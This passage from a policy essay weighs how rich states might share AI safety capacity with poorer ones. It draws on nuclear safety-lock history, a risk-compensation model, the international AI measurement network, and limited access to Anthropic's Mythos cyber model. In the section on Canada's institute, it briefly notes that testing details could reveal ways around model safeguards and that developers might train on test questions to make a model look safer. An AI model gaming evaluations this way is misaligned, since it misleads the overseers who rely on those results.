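| Pakistan | 2001–11 | Complex | Too limited | Withheld it |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Close | Shared it |

American and Russian weapons scientists began visiting each other's laboratories in 1992 and worked together for years. China's contacts with the United States were mostly in civilian fields. Siegfried Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory when its exchanges with Chinese weapons scientists began in the 1990s. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that China came late to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety,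 and was eager to learn. Those exchanges ended around 1999, after Americans accused China of stealing warhead designs. In Pakistan, the United States paid for fences, detectors and training but did not supply the more complex devices, and Pakistani officers worried that American equipment might contain a hidden off switch.

Politics could explain some of this without complexity. Russia in the 1990s was weak, fairly friendly and short of money, while Pakistan had built its bomb outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. With only four cases, nobody can fully separate the effects of trust between scientists and better relations between governments. But if politics were the whole explanation, we would expect Washington to have told the Soviet Union nothing in 1962. Ding's theory explains why it shared information.

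Sharing safety capacity requires contact between states, which takes years to build and is easy to interrupt. In 2016 China and the United States opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. According to NTI (2026), strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, and only the experts still meet, most recently in July 2026.

### Simple and complex AI tools

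An AI safety tool is like the locks of 1962 if a recipient can use it without learning how the giver's best systems work, and like the later locks if explaining it properly would reveal secrets or dangerous knowledge.

| What a state could share | Closer to which kind of device? | What explaining it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Forms and rules for reporting incidents | Simple | Little about how a model works |
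| General testing methods | Simple | Little, since institutes already publish them |
| Repairs for known software flaws | Simple | The flaw itself, to anyone who has not installed the repair |
| Security for ordinary data centres | Mostly simple | Little beyond standard practice |
| Protection of model weights from foreign spies | Complex | How the giver guards its own models |
| Tests for help with biological or cyber attacks | Complex | Dangerous information, and ways around a model's safeguards |
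| Methods for training safer models | Complex | How to train more capable ones |

Training methods are hard to share because those that make AI systems safer often make them more useful too. Training on human feedback, which researchers developed partly to make AI systems do what people want, also helped turn language models into popular products. A leading state that taught a rival its latest version of such a method might help the rival catch up. Hardware limits on chips are also hard to share, because the recipient would need to inspect the design before trusting it.

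RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the nuclear locks to make a similar distinction. It suggests that cooperation on incident reporting and risk-management procedures may be safer than cooperation on technical matters. That would avoid leaks but build little of the technical trust that complex devices need. RAND acknowledges that later cooperation may depend on experts having dealt with one another earlier. Joint testing of older, public models might give experts some practice at working together without exposing the newest systems.

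Most poorer states have less need for the complex tools. Malawi, for example, needs people who can tell whether a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in Chichewa, and a simple test is often enough for that. It has no frontier model or secret training methods to protect. India and Brazil are more likely to need the complex tools because their companies train large models.

### When safety encourages risk

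A safer technology can cause more accidents if people use it more. Suppose a government uses a system twice, with a 10 per cent chance of a serious accident each time. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. If better safety cuts the risk to 5 per cent per use and the government, reassured, uses the system five times, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. With four uses, the chance would be slightly lower than the original 19 per cent.

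*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), analyses this *risk compensation* between rival states. In its model, two states compete to be the first to use a risky technology successfully, and one starts out knowing more than the other. In each round, a state can wait and learn, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it knows enough, use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. The paper defines *enmity* as how bad losing to the rival is compared with a disaster. At an enmity of 0.3, losing is 30 per cent as bad as a disaster.

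With the settings that Stafford and colleagues use for their two charts, the chance that the race ends in disaster works out as follows.

| Risk of disaster when a state uses its most powerful version | Mild rivals (enmity 0.3) | Bitter rivals (enmity 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | about 4% | about 24% |
| 16% | about 17% | about 17% |
| 6% | about 6% | about 6% |

When the powerful version is very dangerous, mild rivals avoid it. They wait, or use the weaker version if they draw level. Reducing the danger from 22 to 16 per cent makes both willing to use the powerful version, so the overall risk more than quadruples. Even a reduction to 6 per cent leaves them slightly worse off than they were at 22 per cent. Bitter rivals were already using the powerful version at 22 per cent, so every reduction in the danger helps them.

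These numbers come from illustrative settings, not measurements. They also depend on the assumption that the rivals settle on the least dangerous pattern of behaviour, which real governments might not manage. Stafford and colleagues found broadly the same result with more than two states, and when a disaster mainly hurt the state that caused it. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major armed forces have held back from using for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. A modest improvement in safety might persuade those forces that the weapons were ready to use.

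The effect should be weak where states already use the most dangerous version, which is more likely when they are bitter rivals, and where the improvement is very large. If the risk per use in the first example had fallen from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the government could have used the system 20 times before the total risk came close to its old level of 19 per cent. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait until they can offer a large improvement, or work on making a less powerful version safe enough for states to prefer it.

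The type of help poorer states receive also matters. Repairing a hospital's software gives its government no new weapon. Testing a chatbot may lead a health ministry to use it more, but the extra use can be worth some added risk if the chatbot helps patients. Risk compensation is most worrying when the extra use mainly serves to defeat a rival.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also suggests that helping a rival catch up partway can be dangerous. A laggard with poor technology has little reason to gamble on using it, because the laggard would probably lose anyway. A more capable laggard may gamble if it badly wants to win, but becomes more careful if it draws level. Safety help that also teaches a state to build advanced systems could move it into this reckless middle position. Malawi is too far behind for that, but a more advanced country with a dangerous neighbour might not be.

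### One poorer member

In November 2024, several governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the main official group for sharing testing methods. In late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops "safety", which may make the group easier for some governments to support but also makes its purpose less clear.

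NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* lists the network's ten members as Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kenya is the only poorer state. India set up a safety institute in 2025 but is not a member, and neither is Brazil or China.

Members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good testing practice. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the guide covers choosing a test that fits the question, making results comparable, and getting a model to perform at its full ability. AISI also showed the other members a new engineering handbook.

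Kenya therefore receives methods, tools and a place in the discussion. AISI's account of the Seoul meeting does not mention money, staff or access to unreleased models for Kenya. The guidance is public, so Malawi can read it too. As a member, Kenya can also try to influence the text and get to know the people who write it, which would matter if Ding is right about trust.

The French institute has written advice that would suit a small testing office. It recommends starting with the decision a test will inform, asking what result would change that decision, and running quick tests before expensive ones. A Togolese ministry choosing a system to answer farmers' questions could begin by checking whether the system works in Ewe, and leave tests for biological weapons risks to others.

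Canada's institute argues for openness about methods but advises testers to withhold some details, including data on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber dangers and effective ways around a model's safeguards. Publishing these details could help attackers, and it could spoil the tests because developers might train a model on the questions and make it look safer than it was. This resembles Ding's cases, in which the simple part was open and the complex part was closed. Poorer countries without close ties to a leading institute will have only what is published.

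### Who gets the best bug-finder?

Access to the most capable cyber models is a harder test of willingness to share. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because its skill at finding software flaws could also help hackers. At first only the American and British governments and around 50 mainly American organisations could use it, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*. Australian agencies reportedly got a briefing but no access.

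In early June the company added about 150 organisations in at least 15 countries. Goel's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos* cites a Financial Times report that named 14 of the countries. Of these, only India was below the World Bank's high-income line. The others were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Switzerland and seven members of the European Union. The list also included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, but not Kenya or Singapore, which both belong to the testing network.

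Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that only a small number of organisations in India got access, and nobody has published their names. Canada got access through its national cyber security centre. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model* points out that even Canada depends on the will of an American company, and that some critics think the limited release is partly meant to advertise the model.

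Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible when access is limited. But an attack that disabled every computer in Malawi would affect only about 21 million people, so a small country can rank low even if it is completely exposed.

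Malawians benefit indirectly from repairs to widely used software. Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's powerful AI* reports that Mythos found 271 flaws in the web browser Firefox and one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. A clerk in Lilongwe gets the fixes through an ordinary update, if someone installs it. But nobody abroad will fix a payroll program that a local contractor wrote for one ministry, so the case for giving poorer states access is strongest for national systems like this.

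Countries without access may not have long to get it. Anthropic expected other companies to release models of similar ability, without safeguards against misuse, within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027 counting from June. A country that still lacks access by then could face attackers with better tools than its defenders have.

Giving every government the model would create a different danger, because attackers could also use it to find flaws. A regional cyber centre could instead use the model for several countries and send each ministry a list of the flaws in its own systems. The developer could still cut off the centre's access, as the June restrictions on Claude showed, but ministries would keep the repairs they had already made. Safety help therefore has an advantage over rented computing power, which leaves much less behind when it ends.

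A list of flaws helps defenders only if they can fix them. In *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty*, Jili (2026) writes that models like Mythos raise questions of institutional capacity as well as access. If a ministry receives 500 warnings and its two programmers can deal with ten a week, the repairs will take almost a year, and anyone who steals the list in that time will know where to attack. Donors should therefore pay for repairs as well as the search for flaws.

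### Delivery, response, relevance and side effects

Safety capacity is easier to deliver than compute because guidance costs almost nothing to copy. But skilled people remain scarce, and a well-trained tester in Nairobi may soon get an offer from a company in London. By mid-2026, the most valuable kinds of help had mostly reached rich countries.

Safety help requires only a small change in conduct. A bank has to install a repair, or an official has to report an incident, and donors can measure how quickly either happens. Installing a repair is plainly in the bank's interest, but reporting an incident may not be in the country's interest, because it can scare away customers and investors. South Africa similarly faced travel bans after reporting Omicron. Incident reporting is more likely to work if other countries promise to help those who report and agree not to punish them.

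How much a poorer state's safety capacity matters to other countries depends on the danger. An attacker can use a badly defended computer in almost any country to reach others, so even weak states matter to cyber security. Poorer states can do less about accidents with the most advanced AI models, because those models are in the United States and China. A testing institute in Kenya cannot do much to prevent an accident in a laboratory in California, although it may find a fault in the finished product that American testers missed, especially when the model is used in Swahili.

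Sharing safety capacity can leak dangerous knowledge, and repressive governments may use defensive tools to watch their opponents. Risk compensation is a concern mainly with military uses. Donors can avoid much of the danger by providing only simple tools and repairs.

Sharing safety capacity meets these conditions better than sharing compute does, but partly because it has less to achieve. It can reduce the number of shocks the international order has to survive without making anyone more content with the order's rules. Ding's cases show when the United States shared safety devices, but they cannot show how many accidents the devices prevented.

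### Help or supervision?

A poorer state that accepts this help may have to adopt foreign tests, send incident reports abroad and let a foreign company examine its government's software. It gets no vote on which models American and Chinese companies build or when they release them. Critics can reasonably call this help a form of supervision. The arrangement would be unequal, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty is.

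Supporters reply that people need protection now. A hospital in Lusaka is no safer if its government refuses a repair until the great powers agree to share authority over AI, which may never happen. Safety skills can also make a state more independent. Kenyan testers can examine American and Chinese models before a ministry signs a contract, and publish the results if a supplier's claims are false. Without such testers, a government would gain much less from joining negotiations, because it would have to rely on the companies for its facts.

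This reply is convincing for training and testing methods, which a recipient can use on anyone, including the giver. It is weaker for incident reports and software scans, where most of the information goes to the stronger side. An American company that scans a finance ministry's computers learns where they are vulnerable, and the ministry has to trust that neither the company nor the American government will use that knowledge against it.

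Better terms would answer much of the objection. Frontier AI states could report their own incidents to everyone who reports to them. A ministry could receive the results of a scan first and have whoever ran the scan delete their copy. Poorer states could help decide what the shared tests look for and hold half the votes on the committee that spends the money, as they do in the ozone fund. These terms would give Zambia a say in the help it receives, though it still couldn't decide what an American company builds.

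The testing network has an early chance to try this. Its members plan further guidance, particularly on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Kenya can now comment on the drafts, but Malawi and Togo will see only the finished text. Inviting a few more of the poorer states to help write the guidance would not require either side to reveal secrets, and would cost little more than salaries and plane tickets.
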